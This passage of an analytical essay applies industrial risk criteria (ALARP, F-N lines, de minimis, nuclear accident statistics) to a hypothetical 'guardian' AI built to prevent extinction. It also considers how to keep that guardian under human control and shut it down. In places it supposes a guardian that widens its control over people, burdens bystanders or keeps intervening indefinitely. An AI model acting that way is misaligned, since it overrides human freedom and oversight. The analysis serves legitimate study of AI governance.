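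The risk may not be spread evenly, though. According to Outlook India's *AI Could ‘Kill All Humans’*, Hubinger considers the risk from existing models "low" and worries about future systems that can improve themselves. Suppose this year's risk is below 1 in a million and nearly all of the 10 per cent falls in the last two years of the decade. A guardian that checked only the current year would do nothing for eight years, and might then be too late. Its threshold would have to apply to a longer period, such as the average risk over the next ten years.

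In *We could coexist with superintelligent AI. But we don't understand the risks* (2025), Stuart Russell also suggests a threshold for extinction. He starts from an acceptable chance of nuclear meltdown of 1 in 10 million per year and infers that the acceptable chance of extinction must be between 1 in 100 million and 1 in a billion. The stricter figure is close to 0.1 per cent of the natural risk. But his range makes extinction only 10 to 100 times less tolerable than a meltdown, a very small factor by the standard of the F-N lines. Russell adds that AI systems are 100,000 to a million times too dangerous. That fits a yearly risk of about 1 in 1,000, a tenth of what Hubinger's estimate implies.

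### What the ALARP sum would justify

Between the two limits, the guardian has to compare costs with benefits. If preventing a death is worth £2 million and the disproportion factor is 10, then reducing one year's risk of extinction by 1 in a million justifies spending

8,000,000,000 × 1/1,000,000 × £2,000,000 × 10 = £160 billion.

HSE's *Appraisal values or 'unit costs'* gives a more recent figure of £2,264,000 for each fatal injury, in 2025 prices, which raises the total to about £181 billion. The figure for each injury includes £570,000 for financial losses, such as lost output and health care costs. Without these losses, the total is about £136 billion.

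The disproportion factor makes more difference. HSE has no formula for it, but its nuclear inspectors start from rules of thumb that HSE gave to the Sizewell B inquiry: a factor of up to 3 for risks to workers, 2 for low risks to the public and 10 for high risks to the public. A factor of 2 would justify spending £32 billion, and the factor of 1 suggested above for a guardian would justify £16 billion.

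The sum is easier to judge per person, because the size of the population then cancels out:

| Yearly risk removed | Justified cost per person, factor of 1 | Justified cost per person, factor of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | £20,000 | £200,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | £200 | £2,000 |
| 1 in a million | £2 | £20 |

At Hubinger's level of risk, almost any effective measure would pass. With a factor of 10, eliminating a 1 per cent risk would justify spending many times what the world produces in a year.

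The test might do little to restrain a guardian even in the middle band, as Bostrom's surveillance system shows. He puts its cost at about $140 per person per year, or roughly £108 at $1.30 to the pound. With a factor of 10, the system would pass if it reduced the yearly risk by about 5 in a million. A factor of 1 would require a reduction of about 54 in a million, which is still possible in the middle band.

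But this calculation leaves out the loss of privacy. HSE accepts that a precaution can have drawbacks besides expense, such as lost convenience or less choice for consumers. Suppose the average person would want £5,000 a year to put up with wearing the tag. The system would have to reduce the risk by about 1 in 400 with a factor of 1, or 1 in 4,000 with a factor of 10. In the middle band the whole risk is no more than 1 in 10,000, so the system would fail with either factor. The test can therefore restrain a guardian, provided that its builders assign a high enough monetary value to freedom. If they leave freedom out because it is hard to value, the test will permit nearly any cheap precaution.

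The calculation would also stop restraining the guardian if the loss were infinite, because any reduction in risk would then have infinite benefit and no cost could be disproportionate to it. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) observes that even a negligible chance of existential catastrophe seems to make the severity of a risk infinite, and suggests that ALARP eases the problem. ALARP can do this only if someone gives the loss a finite value.

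Counting future people has almost the same effect. With Kent's 10<sup>17</sup> future lives in place of 8 billion present ones, the £160 billion grows to about £2 million trillion. Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes*, warn that such arguments would justify reducing existential risk even if the present generation had to make extreme sacrifices, so democratic governments can't base their policy on them. They think ordinary cost-benefit analysis already shows that governments should spend much more on preventing catastrophes. A guardian that counted only people now alive would still have a strong reason to act, but its test could reject some actions.

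Testing measures one at a time can also lead the guardian to do too much. In *Death and Destruction*, the economists Martin and Pindyck (2017) imagine a society that faces five major catastrophes. Each would be worth averting on its own, but it may be right to avert only three, because each measure leaves people with less and makes the next sacrifice harder to bear. Martin and Pindyck (2019), in *Welfare Costs of Catastrophes*, estimate that avoiding major pandemics alone would be worth 10 per cent or more of yearly consumption. A few measures on that scale could take half of what people consume even if each passed its own test, so the guardian would have to test the whole set together.

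At the lower limit, the cost test conflicts with the instruction to stop. If a chemical plant has 1,000 neighbours who each face a yearly risk of death of 1 in a million, eliminating their risk is worth £2,000 a year, so little is lost if the owner does nothing more. Eliminating the same risk for 8 billion people is worth £16 billion a year, even with a factor of 1. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) reaches a similar result with a model of economic growth. Even when extinction risk is at most 0.000001, a benevolent planner would give up a substantial share of consumption to avoid it, especially if the planner cares a lot about the distant future and AI makes the economy grow quickly.

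A guardian that obeyed the third instruction would therefore pass up measures whose benefits outweigh their drawbacks. Its builders might still want that, because they could trust a fixed stopping point more than the guardian's estimates of what people's freedom is worth.

### Dividing the total among hazards

The threshold has to apply to the combined risk from all hazards. HSE's limit for societal risk applies to one industrial activity at a time. If a guardian copied this approach and allowed each of 1,000 laboratories a 1 in a million yearly chance of causing extinction, the total could reach about 1 in 1,000 per year, ten times the upper threshold. Kinchin avoided this problem by giving each British reactor an equal share of one total.

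Equal shares are simple but can be wasteful. Suppose engineered pandemics pose a yearly risk of 5 in a million and nuclear war poses 3 in a million, and the guardian must bring the total down to 1 in a million. Removing each 1 in a million costs £2 billion a year for pandemics and £10 billion for war. If each hazard may keep half of the total, the cost is

4.5 × £2 billion + 2.5 × £10 billion = £34 billion.

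If the guardian instead reduces pandemics to 0.1 in a million and war to 0.9 in a million, the total risk is the same but the cost falls to £30.8 billion, because biologists bear more of the burden and armies bear less. The biologists could fairly object that they are paying for a danger that generals create, so the builders may want to limit how unequally the burden is shared.

If natural extinction risk were as high as 1 in 870,000 per year, it would exceed the lower threshold of 1 in a million on its own. A guardian that counted natural risk would have to prevent supervolcanic eruptions or keep tightening its control of people without ever getting the total risk below the threshold. Its builders could avoid this by applying the threshold only to dangers that people create and setting a separate limit for natural ones.

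They would also need to reserve a share of the allowance for hazards nobody has thought of. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues used humanity's survival time partly because no list of natural dangers is sure to be complete. A list of future technologies would be even less reliable. If known hazards took up the whole allowance, the guardian would have to tighten its control of existing technologies each time a new one appeared.

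### Counting the guardian's own risk

Under HSE's rule on new risks, any increase in g, the guardian's own yearly risk, counts against the reduction in r, the residual risk. If a surveillance programme reduces r by 3 in a million but increases g by 1 in a million, its net benefit is 2 in a million. With a factor of 1, that justifies spending £32 billion a year, instead of the £48 billion justified if g did not increase.

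A separate limit on the guardian's own risk, g, would work better than a limit on r + g, which can create a dangerous instruction. Suppose the limit on r + g is 1 in a million per year and g is 1 in 10,000. The guardian can't meet the limit even by reducing r to zero, so it would keep intervening forever. The builders should apply the separate limit before they switch the guardian on. If they gave g a tenth of a total of 1 in a million, g could be at most 1 in 10 million per year.

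That would be extremely hard to achieve with present methods. Axios reports that Hubinger thinks Anthropic has no plan for keeping a superintelligent AI under human control. A guardian might itself be superintelligent, in which case much of the danger he describes would count toward g.

A fatal flaw in the original design is a one-time risk, but it can be compared with the yearly allowance. A 1 per cent chance of such a flaw equals the total risk that the lower threshold would allow over 10,000 years. By that standard, nobody should switch the guardian on. But if the risk without a guardian is already 1 per cent per year, and the guardian would remove nearly all of it, then in about a year it would remove as much risk as the possible flaw adds. HSE's exception for emergency crews covers a similar case. The builders would need to decide in advance whether the guardian is such an exception,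 because the thresholds alone would rule it out when people would want it most.

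## Which assumptions fail when everyone is at risk?

Industrial risk criteria depend on six assumptions that are roughly true of factories and power stations: someone survives an accident and learns from it, the loss has a limit, the company that creates a risk pays to reduce it, the people exposed share the benefit, the risk is small compared with other dangers, and a risk below a certain level hardly matters. All six become doubtful when the possible loss is civilization, but some fail worse than others, and the builders of a guardian AI could make a few of them hold.

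### Survivors learn from accidents

HSE later reviews each of its decisions to check whether the controls worked and whether new knowledge or public concern calls for different ones. Accidents often prompt such changes. In 1993 four young people died on a canoeing trip in Lyme Bay. Deaths in such activities had been rare, and Britain normally reserves licensing for dangers like explosives and nuclear plants. But a public consultation showed that people wanted stricter control, and in 1996 the government began to license companies that run certain adventure activities.

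An industrial limit can start out wrong without doing irreparable harm. Suppose a regulator believes that each of 1,000 plants has a yearly accident frequency of 1 in 10,000, when the true figure is 1 in 1,000. The country will have about one accident a year instead of one a decade, and within a few years it will be clear that the rules are too weak. If a guardian's builders make a similar mistake about extinction, only the extinction itself will reveal it, and nobody will be left to correct the threshold or compensate the victims. *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)* (2014) calls this kind of ruin an "absorbing barrier", a point from which there is no recovery.

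In its framework, HSE sees an "overriding need" to control hazards that may have irreversible consequences, perhaps most of all when nobody knows how likely those consequences are. It also believes that society regards some consequences as too extreme to risk, however unlikely they are. Taken literally, this would put the threshold for extinction at zero. But society can refuse a risk only by refusing the activity behind it, which is possible with a particular reactor but not with the risks that come from people understanding biology.

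The best reply is that people can learn from events short of extinction. Shulman and Thornley point to the Cuban Missile Crisis and to declassified accounts of nuclear accidents and false alarms. They also discuss refuges where a small group could survive a catastrophe and rebuild. A refuge would save few of the people now alive, but it would partly restore the assumption that someone is left to learn. Refuges would also restrict nobody's freedom, so a guardian should consider them before surveillance.

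Builders could also start with a strict threshold and relax it later. If it is too strict, people will live under more control than they need, but they will survive and can ask for a looser one. This works only if the guardian has to accept the change. Otherwise, excessive control could become permanent too.

### The loss has a limit

A cost-benefit test needs a finite loss. The loss is finite if we count only the people now alive. At £2 million each, 8 billion deaths come to £16,000 trillion.

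Counting future generations makes the loss from extinction far larger. The philosophers Toby Ord and Nick Bostrom argue that extinction would be especially bad because it would prevent an enormous number of people from living good lives. *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds* (Tarsney and Thomas, 2020) notes that such arguments all appeal in some way to the "astronomical scale" of the far future. The best-known version assumes that the future population will probably be huge, that those people's lives will be good on average, and that a future with more good lives is better. Someone who doubts the last assumption can still think extinction is terrible for the people it kills, without counting those who will never exist.

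Counting future lives greatly lowers the risk reduction that the guardian's test requires. World output is very roughly £80 trillion a year. If only present people count, a measure must reduce the risk of extinction by 1 in 200 to be worth a year's output. With Kent's 10<sup>17</sup> future lives, a reduction of 1 in 2.5 billion would be enough.

*The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)* goes further and treats the harm from ruin as infinite because it lasts forever, so cost-benefit analysis is no longer useful. But this assumes that humanity would otherwise last forever. If humanity would eventually die out anyway, the loss is finite, though it may still be so large that an ordinary cost test wouldn't limit what anyone does to prevent it.

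The American judge Richard Posner set a limit by rough approximation when he assessed the Brookhaven collider. According to *The Black Hole Case* (2009), a legal study of the fear that colliders might destroy the Earth, he valued each of 6 billion lives at $50,000 and doubled the total to allow for future people, which put the loss from extinction at $600 trillion. On his figures the collider had a net cost of $100 million, so it might not be worth running. *The Black Hole Case* calls the analysis fragile. At $7 million per life, the lowest value that the US Department of Transportation used in 2021, the loss would be 140 times as large. Doubling the total for future people is also a guess, and Kent's figures would multiply it by more than 10 million.

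Shulman and Thornley avoid the problem by leaving future people out. They start from Ord's estimates for the next century, which imply at least a 17 per cent chance of a nuclear war, engineered pandemic or AI disaster that kills at least 5 billion people. If the risk is constant, that is about 1.85 per cent per decade. They propose precautions for the United States, such as better laboratory safety, early detection of new pathogens and research on AI safety. They expect these to cost less than $400 billion over ten years and to reduce the risk in that decade by at least 0.1 percentage points.

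With fewer than 9 billion people in the world, a catastrophe that kills 5 billion gives each American at least a 5 in 9 chance of dying. The precautions would therefore save about 181,500 of 330 million Americans on average. At $7 million each, that is worth $1.27 trillion. Shulman and Thornley discount this by 7 per cent a year for ten years:

$1.27 trillion ÷ 1.07<sup>10</sup> ≈ $646 billion.

The precautions pass this test, and would pass even if the government counted only benefits to Americans already alive, which come to about $517 billion. If the same reduction cost $1 trillion, it would fail the test because it would be too expensive for the United States alone, though a group of countries could share the cost.

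The calculation rests on uncertain estimates of the risk, and Shulman and Thornley don't fully defend their claim that the precautions would remove 0.1 percentage points of it. But they show that a government can take extinction seriously without giving it unlimited weight. They add that spending beyond this level would achieve little, partly because precautions overlap. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that an engineered pathogen spreads and a 10 per cent chance that it then causes an existential catastrophe, for a total risk of 1 per cent. Safer research could halve the first chance, and better detection could halve the second. Either measure alone would remove 0.5 percentage points of risk, but adding the other would remove only another 0.25.

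This may be enough for a government that has barely begun to act, but a guardian needs to know when to stop. Someone who counts 10<sup>17</sup> future lives will want it to continue even at a cost voters wouldn't accept. But a person can care greatly about future generations and still believe there are limits to what anyone may force on people now. Builders who took that view would forbid the guardian certain measures, however much they valued the future.

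### Can ALARP cope with an unlimited loss?

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* suggests that ALARP eases the problem of infinite severity, because a developer may go ahead when further precautions would be grossly disproportionate to the improvement they would bring. But the paper doesn't work through an example.

The benefit in ALARP's cost test is the reduction in probability multiplied by the loss, L. As L grows, the ratio of cost to benefit shrinks towards zero, so eventually no precaution is too expensive to require. A larger disproportion factor makes refusing a precaution even harder to justify. With an unlimited loss, ALARP requires every precaution that has any effect, so it no longer gives the duty-holder a point at which to stop, as it was meant to.

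Anyone who decides that a precaution is excessive has treated the loss as limited, even without calculating L, and ALARP gives no grounds for doing so. This holds even if ALARP is a legal judgement that doesn't need this formula, as in *Edwards*, where Lord Justice Asquith weighed risk against sacrifice without assigning either a price. In the scheme that *Clear, Compelling Arguments* describes, the "risk owner" decides whether to accept the remaining risk. If the risk owner is the company, it stands to profit from going ahead.

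Even if the loss from a catastrophe were unlimited, the guardian's own risk, g, would place one limit on what it should do. The guardian should reject a surveillance programme that reduces the residual risk, r, by 3 in a million but increases g by 4 in a million, because the programme makes catastrophe more likely. But it would ignore how much money the programme cost and how much liberty it took away, and would respect people's freedom only when restricting it made a catastrophe more likely.

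Homeland Security News Wire's *In AI and Nuclear Alike, Extraordinary Claims Need Extraordinary Evidence* objects more broadly that once human extinction enters a risk calculation, almost any sacrifice to prevent it seems tolerable. The article argues for giving probability more weight, since the severity of an outcome is little indication of how likely it is.

The objection holds for an unlimited loss but is too strong for a limited one. If only present lives count, removing a risk of 1 in a million justifies spending about £2 per person, or £16 billion in total, which rules out many precautions. The justified cost then depends heavily on the probability, so exaggerating the probability matters too. If someone persuades the guardian that a measure would remove a risk of 1 in 10,000 instead of 1 in a million, the justified cost rises to £1.6 trillion.

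### Whoever creates the risk pays to reduce it

HSE says a fundamental principle of the 1974 Act is that those who create risks through their work must protect others from the consequences. They normally have to consider only risks that arise from their own business and that they can control. For example, a railway company that raises its fares doesn't have to ask whether some passengers will switch to cars, which are more dangerous. HSE thinks the government could properly consider that question.

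ALARP favours safety so heavily partly because the company profits from the plant while its workers and neighbours face the danger. It therefore seems fair to make the company spend more on a precaution than it is strictly worth. If this goes too far, most of the money wasted is the company's own.

A guardian would mostly reduce risks that other people create, and those people would lose money and liberty as a result. Suppose a measure would prevent harm worth £10 billion but impose burdens worth £50 billion. With a disproportion factor of 10, the measure is compulsory because its burdens are less than ten times its benefit. A company would have to bear the £50 billion itself to protect the public, whereas a guardian would have to impose it on the public, including people who have endangered nobody. The rule can therefore authorize a powerful guardian to burden others, even though it restrains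 a powerful company.

HSE counts only risks the duty-holder can control, and that limit would fail too. The railway company can't control whether people drive, so its duty stays narrow. A more capable guardian can control more, so its duty could eventually cover almost everything people do.

Builders could respond by dividing the duties. Laboratories, AI companies and armies create much of r, so ALARP could apply to them in its usual form. The guardian would act more like an inspector, with a disproportion factor of 1 for its own interventions. ALARP suits g better than the risks the guardian exists to prevent, because the guardian and its builders create g and are ordinary duty-holders for it. The bias towards safety makes sense there, so they should keep adding tests, independent checks and ways to shut the guardian down until the next one would cost grossly more than it is worth.

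Someone who wants a more active guardian could object that the people it burdens are also the people it protects. Londoners didn't cause the tides, but they benefit from the Thames Barrier, and few of them would call its cost an injustice. This argument is good when everyone bears a similar burden, but weaker when the guardian searches a few thousand biologists every day for the benefit of everyone else.

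### The people at risk share the benefit

People tolerate industrial risks for benefits such as jobs, cheaper goods and electricity, but the benefits don't always go to the people in danger. HSE gives the example of a dam, which endangers those who live nearby for the benefit of people further away. But those at risk usually live in the same country as those who benefit, where they can vote, bargain for compensation or move away.

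With a guardian threshold, people tolerate the remaining chance of catastrophe in return for freedom from further intervention. If the catastrophe would kill everyone, they all face the same risk, which is fairer than the risk from a dam, which falls on the people downstream. But they don't benefit equally from the freedom. Suppose a guardian could reduce the yearly risk from 5 in a million to 1 in a million by closely supervising 100,000 biologists, and its builders choose not to have it do so. The biologists keep their freedom, while the extra risk to 8 billion people amounts to 32,000 expected deaths per year. A farmer benefits only if the research eventually leads to something she can use, such as better crops or medicines.

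The assumption holds better for measures that would affect everyone. If the guardian doesn't make everyone wear a camera, the farmer and the biologist both keep their privacy. For measures that affect only a few people, builders could let the guardian intervene but require it to compensate those people. That would spread the cost among everyone it protects, though money may not adequately make up for constant supervision.

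Future people are harder to include. They would inherit whatever freedom the threshold preserves, but only if the remaining risk doesn't lead to a catastrophe first. HSE admits that there is no generally agreed weight for the fear of irreversibly harming future generations. Future people also can't bargain with those who set the threshold, so the authority to set it would have to come from something other than a bargain with them.

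### The risk is small beside other dangers

HSE partly justifies its limits by comparing them with the risks people face anyway. According to HSE, a British man of 20 had about a 1 in 1,100 chance of dying within a year around 1990, and a man of 60 had a 1 in 65 chance. An industrial risk of 1 in a million adds about 0.1 per cent to the younger man's risk and much less to the older man's.

That comparison still works for each individual when the danger is extinction, but not for humanity as a whole. Humanity continues when individuals die, so the relevant background is the natural risk of human extinction, which Snyder-Beattie and colleagues think is probably below 1 in 870,000 per year. On that estimate, a man-made risk of 1 in a million per year, though trivial for a person, would add at least 87 per cent to the background risk for the species.

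Builders could instead choose a small fraction of the natural extinction risk, as the NRC did with accidents and cancer. But a nuclear plant has almost no effect on other accidents, whereas a guardian might reduce the background risk itself. If it learned to deflect asteroids, the natural risk would fall, and so would any threshold defined as a fraction of it. The guardian would then have to control people more tightly because it had made asteroids less dangerous. Builders could prevent this by fixing the background risk at its estimated level when they switch the guardian on. They would also have to exclude man-made risks from the background. Otherwise, a rise in the danger from AI would raise the threshold and give the guardian less reason to act.

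In *Against the De Minimis Principle*, Lundgren and Stefánsson (2020) cite the philosopher Martin Peterson's objections to using nature as a standard for acceptable risk. Peterson points out that some natural risks, such as radon, are serious, and that some man-made risks have no natural equivalent. AI takeover has no natural rate to compare with today's risk. Lundgren and Stefánsson add that the frequency of a natural event doesn't show how much of the same danger people ought to accept.

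HSE's other argument about background risk holds up better. HSE notes that electricity kills about 1 person in a million each year but saves many more by providing light, heat and life support. Some technologies may similarly both cause and prevent catastrophes. A laboratory that studies dangerous viruses might leak one, or it might develop the vaccine that stops the next pandemic. A guardian that closed the laboratory over a small risk of a leak could increase r overall, so it has to count both effects.

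### Risks below the line hardly matter

The de minimis principle allows people to ignore risks below some very small level. A regulator with limited staff has good reason to do this, because it can then spend its time on larger dangers. A guardian AI with an absolute lower threshold would follow the principle more strictly than a British factory owner, whose duty to take precautions continues even in the lowest risk band.

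Lundgren and Stefánsson argue that the de minimis principle, which allows very small risks to be ignored, has no place in rational decision-making. Their main argument is a dilemma about whether to apply it locally or to the whole population over time. Suppose a food additive gives each person who eats it a 1 in a million chance of death. If all 10,000 people in a town eat it, the chance that anyone dies is about 1 in 100, so the town's officials ignore the risk. If 500 such towns do the same, the additive will kill five people on average, and the chance of at least one death is more than 99 per cent, even though each town ignored only a small risk.

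The same thing can happen with a single large risk of catastrophe. Suppose a research programme has a 1 in 1,000 chance of releasing a pathogen that kills everyone. Its managers divide it into 2,000 experiments, each with a risk of about 1 in 2 million. If the guardian ignores anything below 1 in a million, every experiment passes, although the programme's total risk is 1,000 times the threshold. Dividing time has the same effect. A yearly risk of 1 in 10,000 is about 1 in 3.65 million per day, so a guardian that judged each day separately could ignore it indefinitely.

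Applying the principle to the total risk avoids this, but requires someone to calculate that total. For a new chemical, that means estimating its long-term effects together with those of chemicals people may introduce later. Lundgren and Stefánsson think no ordinary decision-maker can do this, and perhaps not even an ideally rational one, since the future may not yet be determined. A guardian could probably do it better than a human regulator, but would still depend on weak estimates.

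Their second argument concerns two playground paints that are identical except that one carries a tiny risk of cancer. A rule that ignores tiny risks treats the paints as equally good, but the safer one is plainly better. Similarly, suppose a guardian notices a cracked seal in a laboratory, which adds 1 in 100 million to the yearly risk of catastrophe, and could have it replaced at almost no cost. If the total risk is already below the lower threshold, a strict instruction not to act would forbid the guardian from having the seal replaced.

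Other philosophers and risk analysts have tried to save the de minimis principle. *Can a knowledge threshold save the de minimis principle?* (Stefánsson and Lundgren, 2022) answers Aven and Seif, who defend the principle as useful in practice. Smith's *Decision Theory and De Minimis Risk* (2022) proposes ignoring possibilities that are sufficiently abnormal instead of those that are sufficiently improbable. *Can the Normic de minimis Expected Utility Theory save the de minimis Principle?* (Lundgren and Stefánsson, 2023) raises three objections to this proposal, and Smith's *In Defence of Normic De Minimis Expected Utility Theory* responds to them. Smith's version would suit a guardian AI poorly, because the disasters the guardian exists to prevent would be highly abnormal and so might be ignored.

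A guardian threshold doesn't have to rest on the de minimis principle, the idea that sufficiently small risks can be ignored. Lundgren and Stefánsson explicitly set aside the question of which risks to accept. A patient may accept a high risk of side effects because a medicine works, without treating that risk as negligible. People could likewise accept a remaining risk of catastrophe because they want to be free.

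People usually excuse ignoring small risks by pointing to their limited time and information. On this view, a guardian AI doesn't need that excuse. Its builders should let it keep studying small risks but forbid it to use force against them. It could then tell a laboratory about a cracked seal, for example, and leave the staff to replace it. The total of these small risks would still have to stay below the threshold, so dividing a dangerous programme into small experiments wouldn't evade it.

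### Which criteria suffer least?

Individual risk limits remain the most applicable when everyone is at risk, because they don't require anyone to put a price on civilization or decide how much worse one large accident is than many small ones. HSE's limit for the public reflects a judgement that nobody should face more than a 1 in 10,000 yearly risk of death from other people's activities. A person has the same claim to that protection whether the danger would kill her alone or along with everyone else.

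An individual risk limit counts a death from extinction the same as any other death. Many people think extinction is worse, at least when they think about the future. Shulman and Thornley cite a survey in which 23 per cent of respondents judged extinction to be uniquely bad compared with near-extinction. This rose to 50 per cent among those prompted to consider the long-term consequences, and to 77 per cent when respondents imagined that future life would be much better than life today. The individual limit is therefore most useful as a ceiling. It is enough to rule out a yearly risk of 1 in 100, but anyone who thinks extinction is worse than the deaths it causes will want a threshold well below 1 in 10,000.

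F-N lines lose much more of their validity when everyone is at risk. HSE based its line on an accident that kills 50 people and doubted that it was valid even for a burst dam. Extinction would kill 8 billion, more than 100 million times as many as that accident. The lines are also no longer useful for comparing accidents with natural disasters, because no society would be left to live with extinction. They may still help with smaller disasters, such as a laboratory leak that kills 100 people, where the death toll is close to what the line was meant for and the survivors can change the rules.

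## Could anyone verify that the threshold had been met?

If a guardian AI must stop intervening once the yearly chance of catastrophe falls below 1 in a million, it has to estimate that chance, and the people it governs need a way to check the estimate. Nuclear power offers some of the best evidence on how hard this is, because engineers predicted how often very rare accidents would happen, and reactors have now run long enough to compare those predictions with what happened.

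### Nuclear predictions and the accident record

By the end of 2012, the world's power reactors had run for 15,247 reactor-years. Raju (2014), in *Estimating the frequency of nuclear accidents*, counts eight accidents in that time that melted a significant amount of fuel in a commercial reactor, or about one every 1,900 reactor-years. The companies behind three newer designs predicted core damage frequencies of between 1 and 7 in 10 million per year. Even at the top of that range, the expected number of accidents over the same 15,247 reactor-years would be only about 0.01.

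Raju concludes that probabilistic risk assessment, the method behind the predictions, is seriously flawed. Analysts may treat failures as independent when they have a common cause. The 2011 tsunami disabled 12 of Fukushima's 13 backup diesel generators at once. If each generator had a 1 in 10 chance of failing in a given year, independently of the others, the chance of losing 12 in the same year would be about 1 in 100 billion.

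The record doesn't show whether the newer designs are as safe as their makers claim, because the accidents happened in older ones. Raju also tried a second model, in which reactors became steadily safer, and still found the makers' predictions almost impossible to believe. But this model assumed that reactors had become at most 50 times safer since the early days. The makers' figures imply reactors at least 700 times safer than the historical average, so the assumption largely ruled out those figures in advance.

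After Fukushima, the NRC responded to critics who made similar comparisons. Siu, Stutzke and colleagues (2016), in *Probabilistic Risk Assessment and Regulatory Decisionmaking*, list five studies that estimated core damage frequency from past accidents. The results range from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 500 per reactor-year, whereas recent risk assessments of American plants gave between 4 in a million and 1 in 10,000. The studies disagree partly because they count different accidents. The table applies four possible counts to Raju's 15,247 reactor-years:

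| Accidents included | Number | Frequency per reactor-year |
|---|---|---|
| Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima | 3 | 1 in 5,082 |
| The same, with Fukushima's three damaged reactors counted separately | 5 | 1 in 3,049 |
| Also two at Saint-Laurent in France and one at Greifswald in East Germany | 8 | 1 in 1,906 |
| Also the Sodium Reactor Experiment, Fermi 1 and Chapelcross 2 | 11 | 1 in 1,386 |

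Researchers also disagree about which reactors are similar enough to group together. The estimate of 1 in 500 covers only boiling-water reactors with certain types of containment. These reactors had three accidents in 1,900 reactor-years, all at Fukushima. Siu and colleagues object that even these reactors differ in their cooling systems, number of generators and the natural hazards at their sites. They add that owners have made many safety improvements since Three Mile Island, so an average over the whole history of nuclear power doesn't describe today's plants.

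These choices affect whether the record contradicts the usual benchmark of 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year. At that rate, 15,247 reactor-years would produce 1.5 accidents on average. The chance of three or more would be about 20 per cent, but the chance of eight or more would be only about 1 in 5,000. The 1 in 5,000 figure overstates the conflict because it treats the three Fukushima meltdowns as independent. The record is harder to reconcile with the benchmark for large releases of radioactive material, which is 1 in 100,000. *Exploring the limits of safety analysis in complex technological systems* (2012) calculates that this rate would have produced about 0.1 large releases in the history of nuclear power, whereas there have been between two and four.

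Checking is also harder when nobody publishes the data. *How safe is nuclear power?* (Rose and Sweeting, 2016) relied on accident lists from the Guardian newspaper and an energy researcher because the International Atomic Energy Agency had no public list.

A falling number of accidents can be misleading too. *Of Disasters and Dragon Kings* (2015) finds that accidents costing more than $20 million have become rarer per reactor since the 1970s. But Fukushima alone caused nearly 60 per cent of the damage from all 174 accidents in the paper's database, which goes back to 1946. A guardian could likewise show that small incidents are becoming rarer without showing much about the largest ones.

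### What a clean record can prove

Suppose a guardian has operated for n years without a catastrophe. If the residual risk is r per year, the chance of such a clean record is about e<sup>-rn</sup>. To find an upper bound with 95 per cent confidence, a statistician looks for the value of r that would make the clean record only 5 per cent likely. Since e<sup>-3</sup> is about 0.05, the bound is

r ≈ 3 ÷ n.

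A century without a catastrophe therefore shows only that r is probably below 3 per cent per year. After the 200 years that Goertzel allows his nanny, the bound would be 1.5 per cent. It would take 30,000 years to show that r was below the upper threshold of 1 in 10,000, and 3 million years to show that it was below 1 in a million. Showing that it was below the threshold from the British F-N line would take more than 2 trillion years, far longer than the universe has existed.

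The nuclear industry can gather evidence faster because 400 reactors provide 400 reactor-years of experience every year. A guardian can't do the same for extinction because there is only one civilization. Even for reactors, the accident rate often remains very uncertain. American light-water reactors have had one core damage accident in about 3,840 reactor-years, which Siu and colleagues calculate is compatible with a rate anywhere from 1 to 80 accidents per 100,000 reactor-years.

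The builders would therefore have to decide what the guardian should do when the record can't show whether the risk is low enough. In practice, the guardian would never stop if it first needed a clean record long enough to show that the risk was low enough. Waiting for catastrophes to show that the risk was too high would mean acting too late, so any workable rule has to rely on estimates that experience can't confirm.

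### When the argument itself may be wrong

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that an estimate of a tiny risk holds only if the argument behind it is sound. Let X be the catastrophe and A the event that the argument is sound. The overall probability of catastrophe is then

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A).

Suppose a report puts the risk of catastrophe at 1 in a billion. Its argument looks solid but has a 1 in 1,000 chance of containing a serious flaw, and if it does, the chance of catastrophe is 1 in 1,000. The possibility of a flaw therefore adds 1/1,000 × 1/1,000, or 1 in a million, to the risk. The total is just over 1 in a million, about a thousand times the report's figure, and almost all of it comes from the possibility that the report is wrong.

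The result depends heavily on the chance of catastrophe if the argument fails, which is usually the hardest part to estimate. If that chance were also 1 in a billion, a flaw in the argument would not change the result. Ord and colleagues concede that nobody can estimate it accurately, but argue that a very low value needs its own justification.

There is evidence that flaws in expert work are common. One statistical model suggests that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 medical papers if they all received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Hospital staff get the dose wrong about 1 to 2 per cent of the time. These figures may not apply to physicists, who have more time to check their work, but physicists also make serious mistakes. In 1954 American weapon designers expected the Castle Bravo bomb to yield between 4 and 8 megatons, but it yielded 15 because their model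 had left out a reaction involving lithium-7. The fallout irradiated the crew of a Japanese fishing boat, and one of them died.

Checking the arithmetic wouldn't have found that mistake. Ord and colleagues distinguish errors in the calculations from those in the model and the underlying theory. Lord Kelvin put the age of the Earth at between 20 and 40 million years because scientists didn't yet know that radioactive decay heats rocks. A guardian's estimate could similarly be wrong because of something nobody has discovered.

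The problem would be worse for a guardian than for a particle collider. Collisions are probably harmless even if the argument for their safety fails, but if a guardian's argument that the world is safe fails, the danger may be as great as many people already believe. Suppose someone would put the yearly risk at 1 in 100 without the guardian's argument, roughly Hubinger's estimate for AI. If the argument has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being wrong, that alone contributes a risk of 1 in 100,000, ten times the lower threshold of 1 in a million. To get below that threshold, the argument would need less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of being wrong, and to meet the threshold from the British F-N line, less than about 1 in 8 billion.

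Extremely small probability estimates can therefore give false confidence. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) cites a physicist who said the probability that the Large Hadron Collider would cause a black-hole disaster was below 10<sup>-40</sup>, and objects that this number is far more likely to be wrong than the disaster is to happen.

Ord and colleagues reject the worry some people have that this reasoning would forbid everything, even dropping a pencil, because nobody can prove that it won't destroy the world. They reply that there is no plausible mechanism by which dropping a pencil would do so, and that the world seems just as likely to end if nobody drops it. They also admit that their own argument might be flawed. But even if there is a 90 per cent chance that readers should take the report at face value, the remaining 10 per cent would raise the estimate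 from 1 in a billion to about 1 in 10 million.

Uncertainty does not justify ignoring the estimates either. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), which compares AI with the *Challenger* space shuttle disaster, argues that people often have to rely on imprecise and disputed probabilities, because doing nothing is also a choice. Similarly, a guardian's decision could turn out badly whether it continues to intervene or stops.

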